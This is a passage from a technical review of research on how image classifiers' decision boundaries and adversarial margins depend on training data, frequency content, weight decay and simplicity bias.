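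The network lost that boundary even though it had classified the coarse images about as well with it as without it. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues conclude that a boundary lasts only as long as the training data contain the features that support it. They connect this to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of networks to lose an old skill while learning a new one.

The experiment also helps to explain the even margins on CIFAR-10. An accuracy of 57 per cent from the finest quarter of the patterns alone means that those patterns carry a lot of information about the class. The margins in this experiment are harder to interpret because, as the researchers point out, the network may have used some of its boundaries along fine patterns to tell the two kinds of image apart.

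### Information that a network does not use

MNIST gives the opposite result. Ordinary networks have a distant boundary along its fine patterns, even though those patterns contain enough information to identify most digits. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues deleted the coarsest 196 (14 × 14) of the 784 patterns from every image. A ResNet-18 trained on the filtered images classified 98.71 per cent of similarly filtered test images correctly, compared with 99.53 per cent for training and testing on the original images. Its boundary was close along the fine patterns and farther away along the coarse ones than in ordinary networks.

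The filtered images still contained information about the class, but the ordinary ResNet-18 had not learned to use it without the coarse patterns, and classified only 15.73 per cent of these images correctly. The ordinary LeNet classified 44.09 per cent correctly. A distant boundary is therefore poor evidence that a direction carries no information about the class. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, but it does not fit well with their main claim that networks are invariant to non-discriminative directions and build boundaries along discriminative ones. On MNIST, the networks were also close to invariant to highly discriminative directions.

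The experiments support a weaker form of the causal claim. Changing the images while keeping the architecture and training method the same changed the margins, so the data help determine which directions are close. But the experiments do not show that the distance to the boundary in a direction measures how much information that direction carries.

### Removing information without removing energy

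Deleting a pattern from every training image removes its information about the class, but it also removes all variation along that direction. Variation can exist without information. In the synthetic experiment of the previous section, the data varied along 99 noise directions that carried no information about the class, and the MLP still had a boundary in those directions.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) separated the two more cleanly in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*. A Fourier wave has a strength and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. Scrambling the phases keeps the energy at each frequency but destroys the alignment of waves that creates edges and shapes. Shao and colleagues scrambled the phases outside a chosen frequency band in 30 or 50 per cent of their training images. They then attacked the trained networks with PGD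 and measured which frequencies the successful perturbations contained.

The perturbations shifted towards the band that the researchers had left intact. So networks can become more sensitive to a band because it is more informative than the rest, even when the energy at every frequency stays the same. Ordinary filtering produced less precise shifts. The perturbations' frequencies are a less direct measure than a margin, but PGD tends to put a perturbation where the network is most sensitive.

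The same study shows that changing which directions are close does not necessarily move the boundary farther away overall. Shao and colleagues examined networks trained to imitate activity in the human visual cortex, which makes them harder to fool. Across these networks and their controls, robustness correlated almost perfectly with the share of perturbation energy between 28 and 56 cycles per image, a band that matters for human object recognition (the rank correlation was 0.98). But steering ordinary networks towards that band made them easier to fool. Steering them towards coarse patterns helped only modestly, even though it changed their frequency profile far more than imitating the brain did. The boundary remains close if it is close in even one direction, so a network gains little if its sensitivity merely moves to another frequency.

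### Do other datasets and measures agree?

In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) dispute the common belief that adversarial perturbations are always fine noise. They attacked networks with PGD and recorded which DCT frequencies had the greatest effect on the top logit. These frequencies were mostly high on CIFAR-10, but low to medium on ImageNet and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with smaller images.

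Image size could explain such a difference, because an object in a large photograph covers more pixels, so its details look coarser relative to the pixel grid. Maiya and colleagues shrank the ImageNet and TinyImageNet pictures and found a similar pattern. The pattern also held for a second architecture, VGG-16, and for attacks that limited the length of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel.

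They also tested which frequencies networks need during training, by setting a random selection of frequencies to zero in the training images and testing on intact images. Dropping 90 per cent of the frequencies in the lowest quarter reduced accuracy by about 2 per cent on CIFAR-10, 10 per cent on TinyImageNet and 35 per cent on ImageNet. Dropping the highest quarter made almost no difference except on CIFAR-10. These results match the margins that Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

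*Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness* (Bernhard, Moellic and colleagues, 2021) compared CIFAR-10 with SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Both consist of 32 × 32 colour images. Adding single Fourier waves to test images caused errors at both low and high frequencies on CIFAR-10, but only at low frequencies on SVHN. As in the low-pass experiment above, CIFAR-10 networks trained on low-pass images were less sensitive to high frequencies, and stricter filters reduced this sensitivity further.

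Bernhard and colleagues trained networks with a penalty for producing different logits for an image and its low-pass copy. On SVHN, the best of these networks kept 41 per cent accuracy under a PGD attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.03 (on a scale from 0 to 1), but the same penalty left 0 per cent on CIFAR-10. The SVHN and CIFAR-10 networks also had different architectures, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data.

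In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) used the same architecture, ResNet-50, for ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and found that frequency sensitivity still depended on the dataset. It also depended on the architecture and the training method. To measure sensitivity, they took the Fourier transform of the loss gradient, which equals the gradient with respect to the image's Fourier coefficients. They then summed the squared gradient over rings of equal frequency and reported each ring's share of the total.

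By this measure, ordinary ImageNet networks respond to a wide range of frequencies, which seems to contradict the steep margin curve. Part of the difference comes from how the two methods group the patterns. A ring of radius r contains about 2πr coefficients, so there are about 31 at radius 5 and 314 at radius 50. If the squared gradient per coefficient were ten times smaller at radius 50 than at radius 5, both rings would still have the same share of the total. The margin measurements use blocks of equal dimension, so they would show this tenfold difference.

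### Results on more recent models

Not all models trained on far larger and more varied image collections follow the ImageNet pattern of 2020. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, was most sensitive to middle and high frequencies. An attack confined to low frequencies had to change pixels by up to 16/255 to do as much damage as a high-frequency attack limited to 2/255.

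Here too, the number of patterns in each band matters. A disc of radius 30 around the lowest frequency contains about 2,800 coefficients, while a ring of the same width from radius 60 to 90 contains about 14,100, five times as many. By the √(D/S) rule, a network equally sensitive to all patterns would have a boundary about √5, or 2.2, times closer in the ring. This is only a rough guide because the rule applies to the length of a perturbation, not to a limit per pixel. But 2.2 is well short of the eightfold gap that Nie and colleagues report, so CLIP does seem to be more sensitive to fine detail.

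Other results confirm that no single frequency profile fits all models:

- *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) finds that an ordinary vision transformer (a network that divides the image into patches and relates them to one another) relies less on high frequencies on ImageNet than the ordinary network for CIFAR-10 does.
- For transformers on CIFAR-10, *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) locates most of the effect of adversarial perturbations at low and middle frequencies, unlike the high frequencies that Maiya and colleagues found for convolutional networks.
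- *HAFI-VLM* (2026) compares three large vision transformers: CLIP, one trained on labels, and DINOv2, which learned from images without labels. The frequency content of their internal features differed markedly between models but hardly changed from one set of test images to another.

The three transformers in *HAFI-VLM* have similar architectures, so much of the difference between them probably comes from their training images and training objectives. Both changed together, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) had already concluded from experiments on four datasets that the frequencies in a perturbation depend on both the data and the model's own bias.

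Attacks with a generous limit on perturbation size can hide such differences. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) reports that perturbations confined to either low or high frequencies fooled vision-language models, which answer questions about images, when each pixel could change by up to 8/255. The boundary therefore lies within this limit in both frequency bands, but the result doesn't show which band it is closer in.

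### Frequency shortcuts

Averages over a whole dataset can also hide what happens in individual classes. *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) looked for frequency shortcuts, which are small sets of frequencies that are enough for a network to recognise a particular class.

The first experiment used artificial images made by adding waves together. In each of four datasets, one class contained waves from a single frequency band, while the other three classes contained waves from several bands. A ResNet-18 learned to recognise the single-band class first in all four datasets, even when that band was the highest. In this case the network began with whatever made a class easiest to tell apart, so networks do not always learn coarse patterns first.

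Wang and colleagues found something similar in ten classes from ImageNet. Photographs of zebras have unusually strong middle and high frequencies, and the network learned to identify zebras early in training. The researchers removed one frequency at a time from the images of each class, and then kept only the 5 per cent of frequencies whose removal raised the loss most. A ResNet-18 still recognised 80 per cent of the zebras in these filtered images, compared with 96 per cent in the full images. For airliners, the figure fell from 96 to 8 per cent. When the researchers kept only the zebra frequencies in images of the other classes, the network labelled 12 per cent of them "zebra".

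The shortcuts partly carried over between architectures. A vision transformer recognised 92 per cent of container ships from frequencies selected using a ResNet-18, although it also gave that label to a quarter of the other filtered images. This suggests that the shortcut comes mainly from the training images. Altering those images changed the shortcuts but did not reliably remove them. AutoAugment, a standard set of random alterations, cut the score for filtered zebras from 80 to 26 per cent, but another set, AugMix, raised the score for container ships from 54 to 88 per cent.

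Testing frequencies one at a time can miss those that matter only in combination. In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) instead tested random groups of frequencies, kept the groups that gave the lowest loss for a class, and searched within them for smaller groups. With about 5 per cent of the frequencies, the ResNet-18 recognised 88 per cent of airliners, compared with only 8 per cent under the earlier method. The earlier method had missed this ability because none of these frequencies stood out on its own.

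Any fixed frequency basis, including the one behind the margin curves, can miss a direction in which the boundary is close. A line or an edge in a photograph is a combination of many waves, and the combination changes with its position and angle. Repeated searches on CIFAR-10 selected different frequencies for aeroplanes from run to run, though they all produced similar stripes at different angles. A block of DCT patterns may contain only part of such a feature, so the margin in every block can be long even if the boundary is close along the feature. The image-by-image search of Paiton and colleagues avoids this problem.

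The faster search made it possible to study all thousand ImageNet classes. The most extreme case was "window screen". A ResNet-18 recognised 66 per cent of the full images but 94 per cent of those reduced to the selected frequencies, so the other frequencies seem to have hindered recognition. The 94 per cent may exaggerate how specific the shortcut is, because the score counts only images of window screens, and the filtering could make images of other classes look like window screens too.

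A shortcut helps on new images if it still predicts their class. Networks did better on classes with shortcuts than on other classes when ImageNet photographs had added noise, blur or bad weather. They did worse on the shortcut classes when the images were cartoons, paintings and other renditions, which lack the original textures.

A feature can even fail on new images of the same kind. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* describes a 2026 experiment on STL10, a set of everyday photographs. A ResNet-18 was trained on images in which only the high frequencies matched the label, while the low frequencies came from other, randomly chosen images. It reached high accuracy on the training images but did poorly on new ones. A network can therefore build boundaries along patterns that separate its training images but are of little use for classifying new ones.

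### Relying on the less informative frequencies

The MNIST experiment showed that networks can leave useful information unused, but this barely reduced their accuracy, since they already classified over 99 per cent of the digits correctly. Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, found cases where it does reduce accuracy. They studied images in which texture matters more than shape, including tissue samples, fabrics and types of ground.

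Researchers removed one diagonal of the DCT grid at a time from the test images and measured how much the networks' accuracy fell. The networks relied mostly on a few of the lowest frequencies, which tend to reflect shading, camera effects and other features of the background. The researchers then deleted the lowest frequencies from both the training and test images and trained new networks. Accuracy rose by up to 10 per cent, and the new networks relied more evenly on the rest of the spectrum. The higher frequencies predicted the class better, but the networks made little use of them when the lower ones were available.

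The networks' reliance on low frequencies also made them vulnerable to fog, which mainly alters coarse patterns. Fog reduced their accuracy by as much as 70 per cent, and deleting the lowest frequencies recovered up to 40 per cent. Şirin and colleagues found similar shortcuts in other architectures, including vision transformers, and in some simple classifiers trained on the features of large pretrained models such as CLIP and DINOv2.

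On CIFAR-10, deleting low frequencies raised accuracy by only 0.6 per cent, little more than the variation between training runs. The networks relied on a wider range of frequencies, though still mostly on the lower ones. This is compatible with the nearly even margins. Coarse patterns have more energy, so deleting one usually changes an image much more than deleting a fine one, whereas margins are measured by the length of the change.

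## Why does training remove sensitivity to uninformative directions, and when does it fail to?

A direction is uninformative if the training data vary along it without regard to class (a noise direction) or do not vary along it at all (an empty direction). The 99 noise coordinates in the one-feature experiment are noise directions. The low-pass version of CIFAR-10 has 2,304 empty directions out of 3,072, because every training image has a coefficient of zero for the deleted patterns.

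Gradient descent can correct sensitivity to noise because that sensitivity raises the training loss. Sensitivity to an empty direction doesn't affect the loss, so gradient descent can't correct it.

### How noise shrinks the weight on it

Take a linear model that learns to match labels y of +1 and −1 by minimising squared error. Let n be an input's component along a noise direction, with mean zero and variance σ², unrelated to the class or to the other components. Let v be the model's weight on n, and s the part of the output that comes from everything else. The loss on one example is ½(s + vn − y)², and its slope with respect to v is

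n(s − y) + vn².

The term n(s − y) averages to zero across examples, by the same cancellation as in the one-step proof. Along an informative direction, the matching terms add up until the output approaches the label.

The term vn² does not cancel. It averages σ²v, so a step of size η multiplies v by 1 − ησ². Any weight on noise makes the output fluctuate, which raises the squared error, and gradient descent reduces the weight. Weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks all weights slightly at every step, adds a term with strength λ:

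v ← (1 − ησ² − ηλ)v.

The table shows how much of the initial weight this rule leaves when η is 0.01.

| Variance σ² | After 1,000 steps | After 100,000 steps | After 100,000 steps with λ = 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004% | almost none | almost none |
| 1/250 | 96% | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| 0 (empty direction) | 100% | 100% | 61% |

The middle row is realistic. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) report in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* that 216 directions contain 95 per cent of the variance of CIFAR-10. The other 2,856 directions share the remaining 5 per cent, so their average variance is about 250 times smaller than that of the first 216.

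Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, argue that slow convergence along low-variance directions causes adversarial vulnerability when the high-variance directions alone cannot separate the classes. They support this with theory for logistic regression and a two-layer linear network. In their experiments, robustness improved greatly when they trained for much longer or used second-order methods, which adjust the step size to the curvature of the loss in each direction.

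As in the one-step proof, chance correlations in a finite training set keep v from reaching exactly zero. More passes through the same data don't help, because each pass contains the same correlations.

### What a network gains by ignoring noise

*When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2020) compares neural networks with kernel methods, which base predictions on the similarity between a new input and each training input. The similarity measure is fixed in advance, so a kernel method cannot learn to ignore a direction.

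In their model, inputs have d dimensions, but the target depends on only d₀ of them. The variance is r² in each of those signal dimensions and 1 in each of the others. Ghorbani and colleagues prove that a kernel method's need for data depends on an effective dimension,

d_eff = max(d₀, d/r²),

and that learning a polynomial of degree ℓ takes roughly d_eff to the power ℓ examples. In their simulations, d was 1,024 and d₀ was 16. If signal and noise have equal variance, the effective dimension is 1,024, and a quadratic target needs on the order of a million examples. If the signal has 64 times the variance of the noise, the effective dimension falls to 16 and the requirement to a few hundred. (The formula describes growth in very high dimensions, so these numbers are only a rough guide.)

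For a two-layer network, they prove an upper limit on the approximation error that depends on d₀ and not on r, by choosing first-layer weights that lie within the signal dimensions. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues cite this work as theoretical support for their claim that networks become invariant to noise, but the theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them.

The experiments are more direct evidence. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the network and the kernel methods were about equally accurate at first, but adding noise to the fine patterns of both training and test images reduced the kernel methods' accuracy far more than the network's. A convolutional network on CIFAR-10 also lost less accuracy than its matching kernel when random noise replaced the coarse patterns. In the simulations, however, the network's test error rose as the signal's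 variance fell towards that of the noise, which the theorem does not explain.

### When gradient descent finds the relevant directions

Mousavi-Hosseini, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks Efficiently Learn Low-Dimensional Representations with SGD*, prove that training can find them. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is gradient descent on one example or a small batch at a time. They consider a two-layer network whose target depends on k directions of a d-dimensional input, and proceed as follows:

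1. They show that the average gradient for the first-layer weights W is the sum of two parts. One part always lies within the k relevant directions. The other is (H + λI)W, where H is a matrix that depends on the current network, I is the identity matrix and λ is the weight decay.
2. Outside the relevant directions, only (H + λI)W acts. Each step therefore multiplies the irrelevant weights by I − η(H + λI), the network's version of the factor 1 − ησ² − ηλ.
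3. If λ is large enough to outweigh any negative part of H, those weights shrink at every step.
4. With SGD on T fresh examples, the remaining irrelevant weight per unit is at most of order √(d/T), so halving this limit takes four times as much data.

The proof needs weight decay because minimizing the loss alone may not remove irrelevant weights. Suppose two linear units feed equally into the output, one with weight v on a noise direction and the other with −v. Their contributions cancel, so reducing the loss doesn't require changing either weight. In a network of ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative, the cancellation can fail at inputs where only one of the two is active. The remaining weight could then make the network sensitive to noise at those inputs. In a simulation by Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues, the weights did not converge to the relevant direction without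 weight decay.

The theorem's assumptions are strong. The inputs are Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, training updates only the first layer, and each example is used only once. For m ReLU units with output weights of at most 1/m, the weight decay λ must also exceed about 0.97/m, which makes the decay comparable in strength to the gradient of the loss.

*How Neural Networks Learn the Support is an Implicit Regularization Effect* (2024) argues that SGD on small batches can shrink the first-layer weights on irrelevant inputs without explicit regularisation. It separately proves that, with weight decay, these weights shrink exponentially to zero in linear networks and in ReLU networks trained on one example at a time.

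A lack of weight decay may explain why the MLP's boundary in the one-feature experiment was only about a third as far away in the noise directions as logistic regression's. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained that MLP for 500 epochs without weight decay or any other explicit regularisation. Some random initial weights on the noise could have remained in its hidden layers, unless SGD alone removed them. Logistic regression has just one weight per direction, so weights cannot cancel each other out and go uncorrected. Repeating the experiment with weight decay would test this inference.

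Losing the irrelevant weights does not guarantee that a network learns the relevant ones, because all-zero weights also satisfy the convergence theorem. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues prove separately that a ReLU network can learn a target that rises or falls steadily along a single direction, using a number of examples roughly proportional to d. Other targets are harder. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) derives lower bounds on what SGD needs, based on first-layer weights that fail to capture the relevant directions. It covers any architecture with a linear first layer, including MLPs and transformers.

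### The average gradient outer product

Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, propose a general rule for which directions the first layer amplifies. Let ∇f(xᵢ) be the gradient of the network's output with respect to its input at training point xᵢ. The average gradient outer product over n points is the matrix

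A = (1/n) Σ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ.

For a direction v of length 1, vᵀAv is the average squared slope of the output along v, and vᵀWᵀWv is the squared length of Wv, which measures how strongly the first layer responds to v. If WᵀW is proportional to A, as conjectured, the first layer responds most strongly to the directions that most affect the output. These directions tend to have short margins, because in the linear formula a steeper slope means a closer boundary.

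For fully connected networks on four tasks with photographs of faces, the correlation between the two matrices was at least 0.97. The matrices also showed that a network that detected lipstick with 90.79 per cent accuracy relied, unexpectedly, on the eyes. Replacing everyone's lips with those of one person lowered its accuracy by only 3.66 points, but replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.22.

Another of their experiments shows that a network can fit its training data well before it finds the most useful direction. The task was to tell aeroplanes from trucks in 553 images, each with a small star in the corner whose colour indicated the class. The network soon reached nearly 100 per cent accuracy in training but only about 80 per cent on test images. With further training, the first layer began to emphasise the star, and test accuracy rose to 99.38 per cent.

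The conjecture does not fully explain invariance, though. The input gradient passes through W, so an irrelevant weight left over from initialisation can appear in both A and WᵀW. The two matrices can then agree even if the network is still sensitive to noise. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found a median correlation above 0.85 between the matrices in tests on 121 tabular datasets, but they removed these leftover weights by starting the first layer near zero and subtracting its initial weights before the comparison.

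Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, also found a case where the conjecture fails. The target was 0.02x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, and almost all the inputs were the point (1, 1, 0, 0). The gradient there is (0.02, 0.02, 0, 0), so A was concentrated on the first two coordinates. The trained weights were mostly on the other two, and the similarity between the matrices was below 0.068, where 1 is a perfect match.

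The example also shows that gradients can be misleading about margins. Suppose the label is the sign of the output. At (1, 1, 0, 0) the output is 0.02, and bringing it to zero using only the first two coordinates takes a change of length 1. Changing x₃ to 0.141 and x₄ to −0.141 also brings it to zero, with a change of length 0.2. The boundary is therefore five times closer in the plane of x₃ and x₄, although the gradient in that plane is zero.

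### Why empty directions keep their initial weights

In a fully connected first layer, each unit computes w·x from its own weights w. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss on example xᵢ with respect to w is always a scalar multiple of xᵢ. The label, the loss and the later layers affect only the scalar.

Every update is therefore a weighted sum of training inputs. Momentum, which carries over part of the previous updates, only adds more such sums. If v is perpendicular to every training input, no update changes w·v, which keeps its random initial value however long training lasts. (Adam, a popular optimiser that rescales the update for each weight separately, can break this rule.)

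Suppose a linear classifier trains on the points (1, 0) and (−1, 0), starting from weights (0.1, 0.5). Training might raise the first weight to 4, but it cannot change the second. At (1, 0), the boundary is then 4/0.5 = 8 away along the second axis. If the second weight had started at 0.05, the distance would be 80. The distance along this axis therefore depends on where the second weight happened to start and on how large the output has grown.

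Melamed and colleagues turn this into a theorem about two-layer ReLU networks with m hidden units. The training data lie in a subspace that leaves ℓ of the d input directions empty. Only the first layer trains, and its initial weights have the standard variance of 1/d. At any input in the subspace where k units are active, the part of the gradient that points in the empty directions almost certainly has a length of at least

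√(kℓ / 2md).

For MNIST images reduced to 32 directions, ℓ is 752 and d is 784. If half the units are active, the lower limit is 0.49 and the corresponding upper limit is 0.98. Neither limit depends on the labels or the length of training.

A steep slope does not guarantee a nearby boundary, so they also construct a perturbation that flips the label. For an image with a positive output, they take the part of each unit's initial weight vector that lies in the empty directions, then add these parts for units that lower the output and subtract them for units that raise it. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so moving the image along the resulting vector activates the units that lower the output without strengthening the others. The same perturbation works for every image in the subspace, with its sign reversed for images of the other class.

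The required perturbation has length at most 8√2 · |N(x)| · (m/k′) · √(d/ℓ), where N(x) is the network's output and k′ is the number of active units that push against the current label. If the share of empty directions (ℓ/d) and the share of these active units (k′/m) stay constant, this bound grows only with |N(x)|. The length of a typical image grows with √d, so in high dimensions the perturbation is small relative to the image.

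The theorem is much more limited at the size of real images, because it requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1)log(m²d). With 784 inputs, no network with more than three hidden units meets that condition. Melamed and colleagues call this a limitation of their proof technique, and they found the same effect in experiments with larger and deeper networks.

### Smaller initial weights and weight decay

If sensitivity in directions where the data does not vary comes from the initial weights, making those weights smaller should reduce it. Melamed and colleagues prove that reducing the variance of the initial weights from 1/d to 1/(2d²), where d is the number of inputs, limits the gradient in these directions to 1/√d, or 0.036 for 784 inputs. Weight decay has a similar effect because it shrinks all weight components, including those that the data does not affect. After T steps with learning rate η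 and decay coefficient λ, it multiplies the limit on the gradient by (1 − ηλ)ᵀ.

In three-layer networks, dividing the initial first-layer weights by a larger factor moved the decision boundary farther away in the empty directions, where the data does not vary, but had almost no effect within the data's own subspace. The experiments used MNIST reduced to 32 directions and a set of random points on a sphere, with projected gradient descent (PGD) measuring the distance to the boundary at 200 points. The distance also increased when PGD could search in every direction, so the sensitivity to empty directions had been making the networks easier to fool.

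With weight decay, training that fully converges removes the leftover weights. At convergence, the decay exactly balances the gradient of the loss, which is the condition Boix-Adsera and colleagues start from. The gradient for the first-layer weights is a weighted sum of training inputs, so those weights must be one too, and they have no component in the empty directions. Boix-Adsera and colleagues do not draw this conclusion themselves, but it follows directly from their starting condition. The argument holds for networks of any depth.

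But convergence can take a long time. In five-layer networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the theorem's relation held closely at the end of training, but on CIFAR-10 it matched poorly for most of training. *Subspace Networks* (2025) reports that parts of the weights that receive negligible gradients similarly shrink exponentially under AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient update.

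### Why did networks trained on low-pass images become invariant?

Low-pass CIFAR-10 images have no content in three quarters of their directions. By the argument above, a fully connected network trained on them without weight decay would stay sensitive to all of those directions, but the convolutional networks of Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues became nearly invariant to the missing frequencies. In the finest block of patterns, even the 5th percentile of the margins was 5.05.

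Weight decay alone could explain why networks trained from scratch lose sensitivity to uninformative directions. The researchers trained for 50 epochs in batches of 128, with a weight decay of 0.0005 and a momentum of 0.9. The learning rate rose to 0.21 and fell again, averaging about 0.105 over roughly 19,500 steps. In standard implementations, a momentum of 0.9 makes the decay about ten times as strong. A weight that received no gradient from the data would therefore shrink by a factor of e^(19,500 × 0.105 × 10 × 0.0005), or more than 20,000.

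Weight decay explains the other experiments less well. In the forgetting experiment, the researchers removed the fine images and then trained for 30 epochs with a learning rate that fell steadily from 0.05. With the same decay, momentum and batch size, about 23 per cent of an unused weight would remain, yet they report that the boundaries along fine patterns disappeared completely. The ordinary DenseNet-121 also became invariant after only a few more epochs on low-pass images at a small learning rate. Five epochs at a rate of 0.01, for example, would remove less than a tenth of an unused weight.

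Shared filters may account for the rest. A three-by-three convolutional filter for a colour image has 27 weights and is applied to one small patch at a time, so its updates are weighted sums of patches rather than of whole images. Even smooth images contain flat, sloping and curved patches, and combinations of these can produce any three-by-three pattern. Training can therefore change the filter's 27 weights in any direction.

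The same 27 weights also determine the filter's response to fine patterns, so that response cannot stay fixed while the rest of the filter changes. Patches from a low-pass image still vary a little in the direction of fine detail, so the correction that shrinks weights on noise can act there.

This argument shows that training can change a convolutional network's response to missing frequencies, but not that training must reduce that response. For instance, a filter that became better at detecting edges could respond more strongly to fine patterns. Melamed and colleagues leave convolutional networks to future work. Training the same convolutional network on low-pass images with and without weight decay, alongside a fully connected one, would show how much each mechanism contributes.

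## Which feature does a network use when several would do, and how easily does the choice switch?

Ordinary MNIST networks barely use the fine patterns in the images, even though those patterns are informative. The process that shrinks weights on noise therefore can't explain why the networks neglect them. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues studied how a network chooses between informative features by building data in which either of two features is enough to classify every point.

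### A faint linear feature against a strong alternating one

Each point has 100 coordinates, as in the one-feature experiment. The first is +ε for one class and −ε for the other, so a single flat cut separates the classes, but only narrowly when ε is small. The second coordinate puts the points in twelve groups, 10 apart. One class sits at −60, −40, −20, 0, 20 and 40, and the other at −50, −30, −10, 10, 30 and 50. The paper's spacing parameter ρ is the distance between neighbouring groups of the same class, here 20. The classes alternate along this coordinate, so separating them takes eleven cuts, but each cut can lie 5 away from the points on either side. The other 98 coordinates are noise with a standard deviation of 1, and a random rotation again mixes all the coordinates. The direction of the first, linear feature is u₁, and that of the second, alternating feature is u₂.

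The researchers trained the same ten-layer MLP on 10,000 such points for a range of values of ε, and measured its margins at 1,000 points. When ε was below about 0.2, the MLP separated the classes by the alternating pattern and was almost invariant along u₁. Above 0.5, it switched abruptly and used only u₁. It classified every test point correctly in both cases, and changing the random seed made no difference.

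Going from 0.2 to 0.5 moves each point by 0.3 along u₁, a tiny change compared with the noise in a typical point, which has a length of about 10. Yet this change removes the nearby boundaries along u₂, even though no point has moved in that direction.

The MLP also ends up with a much smaller margin than it could have. At ε = 0.5, the closest groups of opposite classes differ by 1 along u₁ and by 10 along u₂, which puts them about 10.05 apart. A boundary halfway between them would be 5.02 from each. The linear solution leaves a margin of about 0.5, or possibly half that, because the margin measured in the one-feature experiment was half of what the paper's formula implies. A linear classifier trained by gradient descent on a logistic loss approaches the largest margin available to it, but this result shows that the same is not true of a deep network in input space.

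Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also tried a weight decay of 0.001, which did not help the MLP find the linear solution when ε was below 0.5. But the MLP then classified only 50 per cent of its training points correctly, which is no better than guessing. It had learned neither feature, so we can infer little from this result about which one it would otherwise use.

### Does training favour straight paths within a class?

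Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues conjecture that training tends to put all the training points of a class in one connected region, joined by straight paths if possible. The linear solution keeps every straight line between two points of the same class inside that class's region. In the alternating solution, such a line crosses the other class's region unless both points are in the same group, which is true of about one pair in six.

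The conjecture builds on *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017). They took pairs of images that an ImageNet network labelled the same and looked for a path between them along which the label never changed. If the straight line failed, they moved its midpoint into the region with that label and tried again on each half. They found a path for every pair, so the regions are connected, and for ordinary images the straight line itself worked about 80 per cent of the time. The regions are not convex, because random mixtures of five or more images with the same label usually fell outside that label's region.

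Connectedness may have little to do with training, however. Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024), in *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, found connecting paths in untrained networks too. They conjecture that such paths are a general feature of high-dimensional spaces, which have many ways around an obstacle.

Straightness is better evidence for an effect of training. In *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, Swaminathan and Akgün (2026) formed surfaces by blending sets of four images with the same predicted label. In trained CIFAR-100 networks, 82 per cent of the sampled points on the initial surfaces kept the label, compared with 7 per cent in randomly initialised networks. The random networks gave almost every image the same label, so the researchers first had to subtract each logit's average. This changes the classifier, so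 the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

Even so, training may not favour straight paths as such. Fawzi and colleagues collected the 200 directions in which a CIFAR-10 network's boundary curved most, and the network was also highly sensitive to changes in those directions. The difference between two random images had only 10 per cent of its length in them, compared with 25 per cent for random noise and 64 per cent for adversarial perturbations. A straight line between two images therefore runs mostly along directions that have little effect on the network's output, so the label would tend to stay the same along it either way.

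The conjecture also doesn't fully explain the two-feature experiment. For every ε above zero, the linear solution exists and joins all the points of a class by straight lines. A preference for such solutions would explain why the MLP chooses u₁, but not why it fails to do so when ε is below 0.2. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues answer that the linear solution is hard for the algorithm to find when ε is small. If so, the value of ε at which the switch happens depends on what makes a solution hard to find, which the conjecture does not specify. They acknowledge that other biases might produce the same switch.

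### Simplicity bias

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) used similar data in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* and proposed a different cause. They define a feature's simplicity by the fewest linear pieces a boundary needs to classify as well as possible from that feature alone. The linear feature needs one piece and the alternating feature needs eleven. They claim that networks use only the simplest feature available and are invariant to the rest.

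Their main dataset has 50 coordinates, one with a linear feature and 49 with alternating features of five bands each. To find out which features a trained network used, they shuffled a feature's values among the test examples, which breaks its link with the label. Shuffling the linear feature reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while shuffling the other 49 together left it unchanged. This held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, several optimisers, dropout, weight decay up to 0.01 and initial weights scaled by 0.1 to 10. The same networks could learn the five-band features perfectly when the linear feature was removed.

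Shah and colleagues placed a handwritten 0 or 1 above a CIFAR-10 photo of a car or truck, so that either one was enough to determine the label. GoogLeNet, a convolutional network, could tell cars from trucks with 95.4 per cent accuracy from the vehicle images alone. When given both halves, it and three other networks relied only on the digit.

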